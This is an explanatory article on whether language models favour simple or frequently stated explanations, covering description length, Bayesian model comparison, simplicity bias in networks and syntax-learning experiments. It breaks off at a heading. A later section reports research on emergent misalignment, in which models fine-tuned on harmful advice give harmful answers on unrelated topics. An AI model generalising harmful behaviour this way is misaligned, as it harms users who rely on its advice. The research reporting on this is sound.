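# Do language models favour the simplest explanation or the most common one?

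## What simplicity and frequency mean, and why they are hard to separate

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In a stage called pretraining, its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's numerical weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They usually train the model further before releasing it as a chatbot or an agent, but much of what it can tell a user about the world comes from the pretraining text.

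Evidence often fits more than one hypothesis. For example, two symptoms may come from one disease that causes both, or from two diseases that happen to coincide. People tend to prefer the explanation that assumes less, as Occam's razor recommends. A language model may also prefer an explanation because it appeared more often in its training text. Which reason governs a model's choices is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because the simplest explanation is often also the most common.

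A preference for simplicity or frequency could be in a model's weights. Several rules may fit the training examples equally well, and the network ends up with one of them. Whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data is its inductive bias. The preference could also arise in how a trained model adapts to the examples and evidence in a prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Or it could appear only in the explanations a model writes when asked. A finding about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a network whose weights favour simple rules may learn "repeat what most documents assert" as one of those rules, and its written explanations will then follow frequency.

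### What counts as simple

Parsimony is the virtue of explaining the evidence with fewer or shorter assumptions. These two aims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates the number of kinds of thing a theory postulates from the number and conciseness of its principles, and gives Neptune as a case where they trade off. Astronomers postulated the planet before anyone could observe it directly, which added an entity but kept the laws of celestial mechanics uncomplicated.

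Description length is a more exact measure. It is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, plus the number needed to state the data given that hypothesis. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes it as L(H) + L(D|H). Suppose we want to describe a set of points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to list. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but its coefficients take about as many bits as the points did. A polynomial between these two extremes usually gives the shortest total.

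The most general version of the idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence and then halts. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The other comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence, so the choice of language hardly matters for long sequences, though it can matter a great deal for short ones. No program can find the shortest program for every sequence, so experimenters have to use a stand-in, such as the number of causes in an explanation or the length of a rule in some chosen notation.

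Probability theory supplies another sense, in which the simple hypothesis is the one that sticks its neck out. Bayes' rule relates the prior (belief before the evidence), the likelihood (how well a hypothesis predicted the evidence) and the posterior (belief after it). For two hypotheses A and B it reads:

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

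A hypothesis that allows many outcomes can give only a little probability to each, because probabilities must add up to one. If a more rigid hypothesis also allows the outcome that occurs, the evidence tends to favour the rigid one. MacKay (2003) illustrates this in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4 each time" fits it, but so does a cubic formula with fractional coefficients, which continues the sequence with −19.9 and 1043.8. If the starting number and the number added can each be any integer from −50 to 50, the family of "add n" rules gives the observed sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The family of cubics allows many possible fractions as coefficients and gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. The evidence therefore favours "add n" by about forty million to one, even without a prior penalty on cubics.

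MacKay also mentions a different reason for doubting the cubic, which is that people meet arithmetic progressions more often. He sets this reason aside by giving the two families equal priors, but we can't set frequency aside this way in a language model's training.

A hypothesis can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), distinguish parsimony by components (few causes, mechanisms or variables) from parsimony by constraints (few data patterns that the hypothesis could fit). Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by the first measure and parsimonious by the second. Counting adjustable parameters can also mislead. Grünwald describes two rival laws from psychology, Fechner's and Stevens', that relate, say, the intensity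 of a light to how bright it looks. Each has two parameters, but Stevens' law can fit more patterns. As a result, it fitted better in 67% of trials even when researchers had generated the small samples from Fechner's law. An experiment that finds a model "preferring simplicity" therefore shows this only for a particular sense of simplicity.

### What counts as common

Textual frequency is how often a claim, or the wording that expresses it, occurs in training text or in the prompt. The frequency of a claim is the number of times the text asserts it, in whatever words. It is strongly related to what models know. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared estimates of how often facts occur in the training text of OLMo, an openly documented model, with the probability that the model recalled them at six points during training. Recall rose roughly linearly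 with the logarithm of frequency, and this relation appeared early in training and grew stronger. The result concerns only whether the model recalls a fact, so it doesn't show what happens when a rare claim competes with a common one and the evidence supports both.

The frequency of a claim differs from the frequency of its wording, because a familiar claim can be put in unfamiliar words. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, compared paraphrases that three human annotators all judged to have the same meaning. On school mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 63.55% correctly in the rarer wording and 71.54% in the more common wording. Their score for a sentence is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words, so a bizarre claim in everyday words gets a high score. The score does not measure how often people have written the sentence, let alone how often they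 have asserted its content.

A claim can also recur within the prompt, as when five retrieved web pages repeat the same press release. This count is independent of the training text, and a user or an adversary can raise it at will.

### Why a good predictor of text copies its proportions

Description length itself depends on frequency. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes, using about log2(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is this number of bits averaged over the text. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to improving the model as a lossless compressor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. The expected code length is shortest when the model's probabilities equal those of the data, a standard result restated in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*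 (2025).

Imagine 1,000 documents on some question, of which 900 assert one theory and 100 assert its rival, with nothing in the surrounding text to indicate which is coming. The cost of encoding the 1,000 choices depends on the probability that the predictor gives to the majority theory:

| Probability of the majority theory | Total bits for 1,000 documents |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 677 |
| 0.9 | 469 |
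| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,005 |

The best predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the majority theory and 0.1 to its rival. The calculation doesn't depend on what the theories assert, so the probabilities are the same whether the majority theory is the simpler one, the more complex one or false. A simpler theory takes fewer bits to spell out, but the code saves those bits only once, and it has to spell out both theories anyway because both occur in the text. Context can change the probabilities. If the 100 dissenting documents all come from one journal, a good predictor will assign the rival theory a higher probability whenever it detects the journal's style.

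Frequency matching means giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training text. It serves as a baseline because a learner that departs from it must have some other preference. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses this baseline on corpora that state one right and one wrong answer to each problem, so frequency matching would give the right answer a probability of exactly 0.5.

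Real networks need not match frequencies exactly, since the table describes an ideal predictor and training stops well short of one. Recovering the text from its code also requires the model, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the bits that encode the model's parameters count too. The usual training loss leaves those bits out. In Grünwald's notation, it contains L(D|H) but not L(H), so any pull toward compact hypotheses has to come from the architecture, the optimisation procedure, limited capacity, or an explicit penalty on large weights.

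People who say that language models "compress" often switch between two notions of information. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, contrast Claude Shannon's theory, in which the information in a message depends on its probability under some source, with Kolmogorov's, which applies to a single string and needs no source. For example, a corpus might have the same telephone number at the foot of every page. If the digits have no pattern, no program much shorter than the number will print them, but a code fitted to that corpus needs very few bits for each new occurrence. A language model is primarily a code of Shannon's kind. Its training rewards short descriptions of the corpus, which is different from preferring hypotheses that are themselves short.

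### A prior from text against the evidence

Simplicity and frequency can both affect a single judgement. Suppose a rigid hypothesis assigns equal probability to 4 possible outcomes, and a flexible one assigns equal probability to 64, including those 4. If an experiment produces one of the 4, that outcome had a probability of 1/4 under the rigid hypothesis and 1/64 under the flexible one, so the evidence favours the rigid hypothesis 16 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the two should now assign the rigid hypothesis a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

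Now suppose that the flexible hypothesis is 19 times as common as the rigid one in the training text, and that a model uses this ratio as its prior odds. Bayes' rule then gives posterior odds of 16 to 19 for the rigid hypothesis, which is a probability of 16/35, or about 46%. A model that has to choose one hypothesis therefore chooses the flexible one.

The same calculation in bits shows how a common hypothesis can appear simpler than a rare one. Under a code fitted to the corpus, naming the rare rigid hypothesis takes log2(20), or 4.32 bits, and naming the common flexible one takes 0.07. Stating the outcome takes a further 2 bits under the rigid hypothesis and 6 under the flexible one, for totals of 6.32 and 6.07. The flexible hypothesis has the shorter total description only because people write about it more. Grünwald warns that L(H), the description length of a hypothesis, can be large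 under one code and small under another, and here it is small for the flexible hypothesis because the code is fitted to the corpus.

The final choice alone does not show how a model reached it. A model that ignored the evidence and repeated the common hypothesis would choose the flexible one, and so would a model that started from a prior of 19 to 1 in its favour and applied the Bayesian penalty in full. If the prior had been 15 to 1, only the second model would have switched to the rigid hypothesis. A further experiment would also separate them. If each hypothesis spreads its predictions afresh and the outcome again falls among the 4, the odds become 256 to 19 in favour of the rigid hypothesis, and its probability rises to 93%. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and experiments need either the model's probabilities or a series of cases in which the strength of the evidence varies.

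A frequency prior can be reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people wrote about the question, 950 favouring the flexible hypothesis and 50 the rigid one. If each had investigated it independently, a reader would be right to take the majority seriously. But if 949 of the 950 had copied the other one, their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond that one person's opinion. The training loss would be the same in both cases if the text were the same.

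### Why the simple and the common travel together

Culture confounds simplicity with frequency, because scientists, teachers and ordinary readers like simple explanations, write them down and pass them on. Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, suggests that theories that are easier to process may spread more, which would give later generations the impression that simplicity had always been the standard. Endress also argues that ease of processing and formal simplicity are largely unrelated. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetric more readily than that it consists of two identical copies side by side, although a mirror image takes one more operation than a copy. If Endress is right, the common theories in a corpus are the ones people find easy to process, and a model that repeats them will look parsimonious to human judges whether or not its explanations are formally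 simple.

Length causes a more mechanical problem. A model's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so each extra token lowers it. If every token had a probability of one half, an answer of eight tokens would be four times as probable as an answer of ten. Simple hypotheses tend to have short statements, so a researcher who compares the probabilities of two statements may mistake an effect of length for a preference about content. Averaging over tokens removes the direct effect but favours answers padded with predictable phrases. To address this, Krestnikov scores whole strings and repeats the measurement on answers of identical length.

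Simplicity and frequency are also hard to separate in wording. To get paraphrases for their experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a model for some sentences with "more common, simpler words" and others with "less common, more complex words". Annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same, but frequency and simplicity changed together, so the gain of eight percentage points could come from either or both.

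### The crossed test

To separate the two preferences, an experimenter has to pit them against each other. The useful comparison sets a hypothesis that is simple and rare against one that is complex and common, with both fitting the evidence. Other pairings serve as controls:

| Pair of hypotheses | Choice if parsimony decides | Choice if frequency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and common, against complex and rare | The simple one | The simple one |
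| Simple and rare, against complex and common | The simple one | The complex one |
| Simple against complex, equally common | The simple one | No preference |
| Common against rare, equally simple | No preference | The common one |

Most everyday questions belong in the top row, so we learn little from a model's good performance on them. A single crossed pair is not enough either, since a learner may respond to both properties. The experimenter should vary the frequency ratio gradually and find where the choice flips. In the example with 4 and 64 outcomes, an ideal reasoner with a frequency prior flips at 16 to 1. A model that flips at 2 to 1 gives the evidence too little weight, and one that never flips is not using frequency at all.

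Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. Participants learned that one alien disease causes two symptoms and that two other diseases each cause one of them. They were then asked to explain why an alien had both symptoms. By changing how common the diseases were, Lombrozo could make the pair of diseases more probable than the single one. Participants still favoured the single disease until the pair was about four times as probable. They appeared to use simplicity to estimate prior probabilities when the information about probability was ambiguous.

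The frequency in that study was the base rate of a disease, which directly affects how likely an alien is to have it. How often texts mention a disease is a poorer guide, because people write a lot about rare and frightening illnesses. To test a language model, experimenters have to manipulate how often something appears in the training text. They can do this precisely if they train a network from scratch on their own corpus. Developers of commercial models rarely release the training text, so experimenters must estimate the frequency from other sources or invent a setting that no text describes.

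It also matters whether the two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well. One disease and two diseases both fully explain the alien's symptoms, so a preference between them comes from the prior. But the rigid and flexible hypotheses differ in likelihood, so preferring one of them may just be correct use of Bayes' rule.

### Whether simplicity is a guide to truth

None of this shows that a model *ought* to choose the simple hypothesis. Simple theories are pleasant to look at and convenient to use, but as Sober (1998) writes in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, it is puzzling how simplicity can be a guide to truth.

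Some philosophers hold that simplicity is in itself evidence of truth. Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this connection as an ultimate principle that needs no support from experience. Harold Jeffreys proposed a formula that gives simpler laws higher prior probabilities. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer, 2009) reviews arguments that need weaker assumptions. One is that complexity has a minimum but no maximum, and probabilities over an infinite list must eventually shrink toward zero, so sufficiently complex theories must be improbable. Another is that complex theories outnumber simple ones, so each complex theory may be less probable than each simple one even if the truth is more likely to be complex.

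Critics reply that the argument from the floor does not show that the simpler of two given theories is more probable, since probabilities that eventually shrink with complexity may rise first. Karl Popper pointed out that Jeffreys' scheme broke the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Defenders can avoid this problem by requiring the squared term to differ from zero. Sober's more basic objection is that parsimony has no general justification and works only when background facts about the subject support it. Dubova and colleagues give a medical example. Assuming that an untested drug does nothing is sensible if most such drugs do nothing, but assuming that aspirin has no side effects would probably be wrong, because aspirin is known to affect the body.

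Grünwald avoids much of the dispute by treating the choice of simple models when data are scarce as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. The strategy can be clever even when the world is very complicated, because a small sample cannot determine a complicated model. But this defence concerns prediction, and someone who asks a language model for the cause of a symptom usually wants the actual cause.

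The likelihood argument, which Huemer finds the most promising, concerns truth and does not require nature to be simple. In the example with 4 and 64 outcomes, the factor of 16 follows from the predictions alone, so even a critic of Occam's razor has to accept it. But the argument does not make the simpler hypothesis more probable before the evidence is considered, and it does not favour either hypothesis when both predict the evidence equally well, as when one disease would explain the symptoms as well as two. The single disease is the better guess if diseases are rare and strike independently, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest people may assume, but the worse guess on a planet where the other two diseases are common enough.

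## Networks choosing between rules that fit the data equally well

When two rules reproduce every training example, they have the same likelihood and are equally common in the data. A network therefore can't choose between them by matching frequencies, and what it does with new inputs depends on its inductive bias. Researchers have set up such cases with small logical functions and the grammar of English questions.

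### What random networks compute

A Boolean function takes a row of zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. Seven input digits allow 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave networks the correct answers for 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit all the training answers. Exactly half of these functions return 1 for any given unseen input, so a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance.

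To find out which functions a network is most likely to compute before training, they set its weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. A function f's prior, P(f), is the probability that random weights produce it. Their main network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express any of the 2^128 functions.

They estimated a function's Kolmogorov complexity by writing its 128 answers in a fixed order and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on repeated stretches, much like file compression. For example, the function that returns the first digit of its input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, so it scores low. In the random networks, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. These networks had not been trained, so the bias comes from the way weights map to functions. Far more settings of the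 weights compute a given simple function than a given complex one.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a related result. If a narrow network, with few units per layer, could have produced the training labels, then a typical random setting of a larger network's weights that fits the data will generalise well, even if all settings are equally likely. Intuitively, a function that needs only a few units leaves many of the larger network's other weights free to vary, so many settings compute it.

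Earlier studies had also found a bias toward simple functions, but they could not vary it much, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing the spread of the initial weights in networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. When the weights are widely spread, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens. They compared two networks of the same size, one with initial weights that had a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 8. They trained each from 1,000 random starting points until it made no errors on the training data.

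When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer errors on the unseen inputs. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. The strongly biased network usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one usually settled on a more complex function. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, the two networks would do equally badly on average across all possible targets. The bias therefore helps only when the target is fairly simple, which agrees with Sober's view that a preference for parsimony has to be justified by the subject matter.

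### Why a moderate bias is too weak

Even in the chaotic regime, some preference for simplicity remained. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This preference was too weak to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The network with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this. If the probability falls only as 2^(−αK), with α less than 1, the total at each level grows as 2^((1−α)K). The table compares the total probability of all functions of complexity 100 with that of all functions of complexity 20:

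| Strength of the bias (α) | Total at complexity 100 ÷ total at complexity 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 256 |
| 0.5 | about 10^12 |
| 0 (no bias) | about 10^24 |

With α = 0.9, any single function of complexity 20 is 2^72 times as probable as any single function of complexity 100, yet a random draw is far more likely to have complexity 100 than complexity 20. A learner can thus favour the simpler of any two hypotheses and still usually end up with a complex one. An experiment that offers a model only two hypotheses could miss this.

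Mingard and colleagues also capped complexity by discarding every solution above a set limit. If the cap was lower than the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. As the cap rose above the target's complexity, the error of an unbiased learner grew steadily, while that of the strongly biased network hardly changed, because its bias already kept it away from complex solutions.

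### Whether training keeps the bias

People normally train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, rather than by drawing random weights until one setting fits. This procedure could introduce its own bias towards some of the rules that fit the data.

Mingard and colleagues tested this with Bayes' rule. A function's likelihood is 1 if it fits all the training answers and 0 otherwise, so any preference among the functions that fit must come from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set of m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. The researchers combined these probabilities with the prior they had measured in random networks, and closely predicted the complexity of the functions that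 gradient descent found, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

Most of the preference in these small networks was therefore present before training. The researchers do not rule out that gradient descent adds useful biases, and they expect much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from these added biases.

They found a similar pattern with images. Networks learned to classify 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, and those with widely spread initial weights generalised worse. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels made the digit task more complex and narrowed the gap between the networks. These tasks were too large for the researchers to calculate likelihoods, so their evidence for the same explanation is the resemblance to the Boolean results.

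### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, they have to choose which one to move. A linear rule moves whichever comes first, while a hierarchical rule moves the one that belongs to the main verb, which requires analysing the sentence into phrases. Both rules move "does" in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", but they give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical.

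Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, gave this task to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They trained each model from scratch, so it knew no English beforehand. The training data contained 50,000 statements paired with their questions, for which both rules gave the same answer, and 50,000 examples in which the model only had to copy a statement. Some of the copied statements had the structure on which the rules disagree, but the model never saw questions formed from such statements until the researchers tested it on them. A model scores 0% if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule.

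The outcome depended on what the model had to predict during training. Models trained to predict every token, as a language model does, averaged about 76% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. The best of four other objectives, which included predicting only the question or only its first word, averaged 60%, even after a search over network sizes. Across five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences, only the language-modelling objective gave consistently high scores. Petty and Frank trained their models to produce only the output sentence, which may explain why they reached the opposite conclusion in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021).

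Which solution is simplest depends on everything the model has to predict. The linear rule may well be simpler for a model that only has to choose the first word of a question. But a language model must also predict the words of the statement, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that one hierarchical grammar for the whole sequence may be simpler than a separate linear rule for each dependency in it.

They also checked whether the less favoured rule was still in the network by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, while leaving all the weights unchanged. One of their models scored 30% on the disputed questions after 15,000 training steps. Switching off one set of heads raised its score to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, although the model still got ordinary questions right. Both of the resulting subnetworks persisted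 through the rest of training, even as the whole model moved toward the hierarchical rule. The linear subnetwork disappeared only when the researchers added training examples that contradicted the linear rule. A model's answers can therefore clearly favour one rule while the other is still in its weights.

### Scoring the grammars

Ahuja and colleagues then asked which rule an ideal Bayesian reasoner would favour. They used a simpler task, in which the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, because they could write complete grammars for it. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the verb agrees with "zebra", as the hierarchical rule requires. The linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks".

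They wrote a context-free grammar, which builds phrases inside other phrases, for the hierarchical rule. For the linear rule they wrote a regular grammar, which generates a sentence word by word from left to right. The prior probability of a grammar G is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that someone makes in writing it down:

p(G) = p(|V|) × ∏ₖ [ p(Pₖ) × p(θₖ) × ∏ᵢ p(Rₖ,ᵢ) ]

Here |V| is the number of phrase symbols, such as "noun phrase". Pₖ is the number of rules for expanding the k-th symbol, θₖ is the set of probabilities of those rules, and Rₖ,ᵢ is what the i-th rule produces. Each extra symbol halves p(|V|), and each extra rule multiplies the prior by another factor below one, so longer grammars have lower priors. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar generates the training data, and the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

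The researchers compared a training set with 120 types of sentence and one with only 12. A type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. They also scored two extreme grammars. The flat grammar is a list of every type in the data, and the one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. The table gives logarithms of the probabilities, so values closer to zero are better:

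| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical rule) | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular (linear rule) | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free one, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38 and has a much lower prior. The context-free grammar has the highest posterior, and transformers trained on these data chose the hierarchical verb almost every time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior, and transformers trained on those data chose the hierarchical verb only about half the time. The order of the grammars' posteriors was the same for all 49 combinations of the prior's parameters tested.

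The result with 12 types is weaker evidence than the result with 120. The linear rule never had the highest posterior, so the experiment does not show that transformers would switch to it if it did. A model that ignored agreement would score about 50%, but so would a model split evenly between the two rules. On the 12-type data, transformers with two layers almost always followed the linear rule, while those with more than four layers showed no preference. The grammars' posteriors were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the posteriors and the transformers' behaviour.

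The researchers also chose to count each sentence type once in the calculation, but the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 of each type if the 120 types were equally common. Counting every sentence would raise the regular grammar's advantage in fit from 23 to about 9,600, far more than the 252 it loses in the prior, and the flat grammar would beat both. An ideal reasoner who treated every sentence as separate evidence would therefore memorise the list of types. The transformers generalised instead, so their behaviour matches the Bayesian calculation only if repeated sentences add little evidence.

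### How the mix of examples changes the choice

The frequency of one kind of sentence can also affect which rule a model applies to another kind, even if every question in the training data fits both rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines centre-embedded sentences, which have a clause such as "who doesn't sing" in the middle. The more common these were in the training data, the more the models adopted hierarchical syntax over shortcuts based on short runs of words.

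The language-modelling objective does not always favour the hierarchical rule either. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested networks trained on speech that adults had addressed to children. Learning to predict the next word before learning to form questions made transformers less likely to follow the hierarchical rule, and made LSTMs, an older kind of network, modestly more likely to. The networks' choices also varied considerably with the pair of auxiliaries in the sentence, which neither rule would predict.

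In ordinary text, several features can help predict the same token, such as a familiar phrase, the style or the topic. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), the loss drops as soon as a model learns the easiest of these, even if it has not learned the deeper ones. The paper's remedy is to train a small model briefly, find the examples it learns slowly, and repeat or rephrase them in the main training data. Developers can weaken a bias toward simple features by making difficult examples more frequent.

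### Small weights and short programs

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little after each update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one class of networks, keeping the weights small is closely related to keeping the program short. For a function f,

smallest possible ‖θ‖ₚᵖ ÷ δᵖ ~ K(f) ÷ log₂ K(f)

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. θ is the network's weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p (the sum of their squares if p is 2). δ is the step between permitted weight values, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

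The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Describing a network by listing its N non-zero weights takes a few bits for each weight's value and about log₂ N bits for its position, so a network with few, small weights has a short description. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero, and then run it. Each non-zero weight can store about log₂ N bits this way, so a short program needs few non-zero weights.

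The theorem assumes fixed-precision weights and a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and gains one position of working memory at each step. Such a network can run any program, which an ordinary transformer cannot do in a single pass through its fixed number of layers. Convergence to the limit is slow. Even for a program of one million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but Musat's construction would use about 375,000 just to store the program.

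If the strength of the penalty suits the complexity of the task, the network that minimises the combined loss has a total L(H) + L(D|H) proportionally close to the smallest possible. Weight decay can thus supply the hypothesis-length term, L(H), that the ordinary loss lacks. But the theorem applies only to the best network that exists and does not establish whether training will find it.

Musat also asked whether random weights in looped networks favour short programs, as random weights in Mingard and colleagues' networks favoured simple functions. The answer was partly negative. As looped networks with independent random weights get larger, almost none have small weight norms if the expected number of non-zero weights keeps growing, and almost none ever produce output if that number stays finite. The bias in ordinary random networks therefore does not automatically carry over to networks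 that can run any program.

### Simple in which language?

Theorems about other architectures connect small weights to other kinds of simplicity. In a review of earlier work, Musat mentions one that relates the weights of residual networks to the size of a circuit of logic gates. Another relates the weights of certain two-layer networks to the length of a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold.

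These measures can give different results, so the same function can be simple for one kind of network and complex for another. One example is the function that returns 1 if an odd number of its seven inputs are 1. A short program can compute it, and so can a circuit of six gates that each test whether two values differ, but a formula in disjunctive normal form needs 64 separate conditions.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) develops this into an objection. A function is simple only relative to a language or a way of parametrising the network, so the choice of language is part of the inductive bias and needs its own justification. In the Boolean experiment, for example, shuffling the labels of the 128 inputs before the network received them would turn "return the first digit" into a scrambled list of answers. The network would then probably find it hard to learn, although the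 relation between the original inputs and the answers would be unchanged.

Mingard and colleagues report that other measures of complexity gave similar results, so their findings are unlikely to depend on the Lempel–Ziv measure. But this does not rule out an effect of how the inputs are coded. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar problem, because it depends on the choice of programming language when data are finite. Musat notes that someone could pick a language to suit any measure of simplicity.

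*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that good generalisation requires a universal bias toward short programs. One objection is that a program's length depends on an arbitrary choice of language. According to Musat's summary, they respond by measuring length relative to all the information that already exists, which makes the choice less arbitrary. But if that information includes a large body of text, familiar claims become shorter to state, so simplicity in this sense depends partly on frequency. Ebtekar and colleagues also leave open whether the bias in real networks extends to all short programs and whether practical training methods preserve it.

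Another reply accepts that the language matters and holds that networks happen to have a suitable one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers this view, in which the world generates data that are simple in that language. Mingard and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the success of networks in many sciences must reflect something deep about nature. That success is evidence for the view, but gives little reason to trust the bias in a field where the true rules are complex in the network's language.

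### Narrow and general rules in fine-tuned models

A similar choice arises in fine-tuning, which is further training of a large language model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on bad medical advice. Both "give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice" fit these examples. Models trained this way often misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the general rule is the simpler one, a simplicity bias might explain this.

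Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a model that had learned only the narrow rule. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which can change the solution that training reaches. No run behaved much better than another on other questions while fitting the training examples at least as well. This is compatible with a bias toward the general rule, but the researchers did not measure how complex the solutions were, and all the runs may have reached the same one.

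The misbehaviour is also less general than we would expect if the model had learned a single rule. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance from advice to computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

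Li and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism by comparing the directions in a model's internal activity associated with misbehaviour after different kinds of fine-tuning. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. Those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. If the model had learned the same general rule from all three, we would expect more overlap.

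Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo a model's misbehaviour almost immediately, largely because the responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make models misbehave and then behave again.

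Some of the spread may come from further training eroding what the model learned in its earlier safety training, rather than from a harmful rule. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misbehaviour on other topics, but the highest-rated ones caused some as well, even though they presumably contained little bad advice to generalise from.

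## Training on contradictory answers

In the experiments on logical functions and English questions, the competing rules agreed on every training example. But ordinary text contains contradictions, such as web pages that give different dates for the same battle, or forum posts with right and wrong solutions to the same equation. If the two versions are equally common, frequency can't explain why a model would prefer one of them.

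### One right answer and one wrong one

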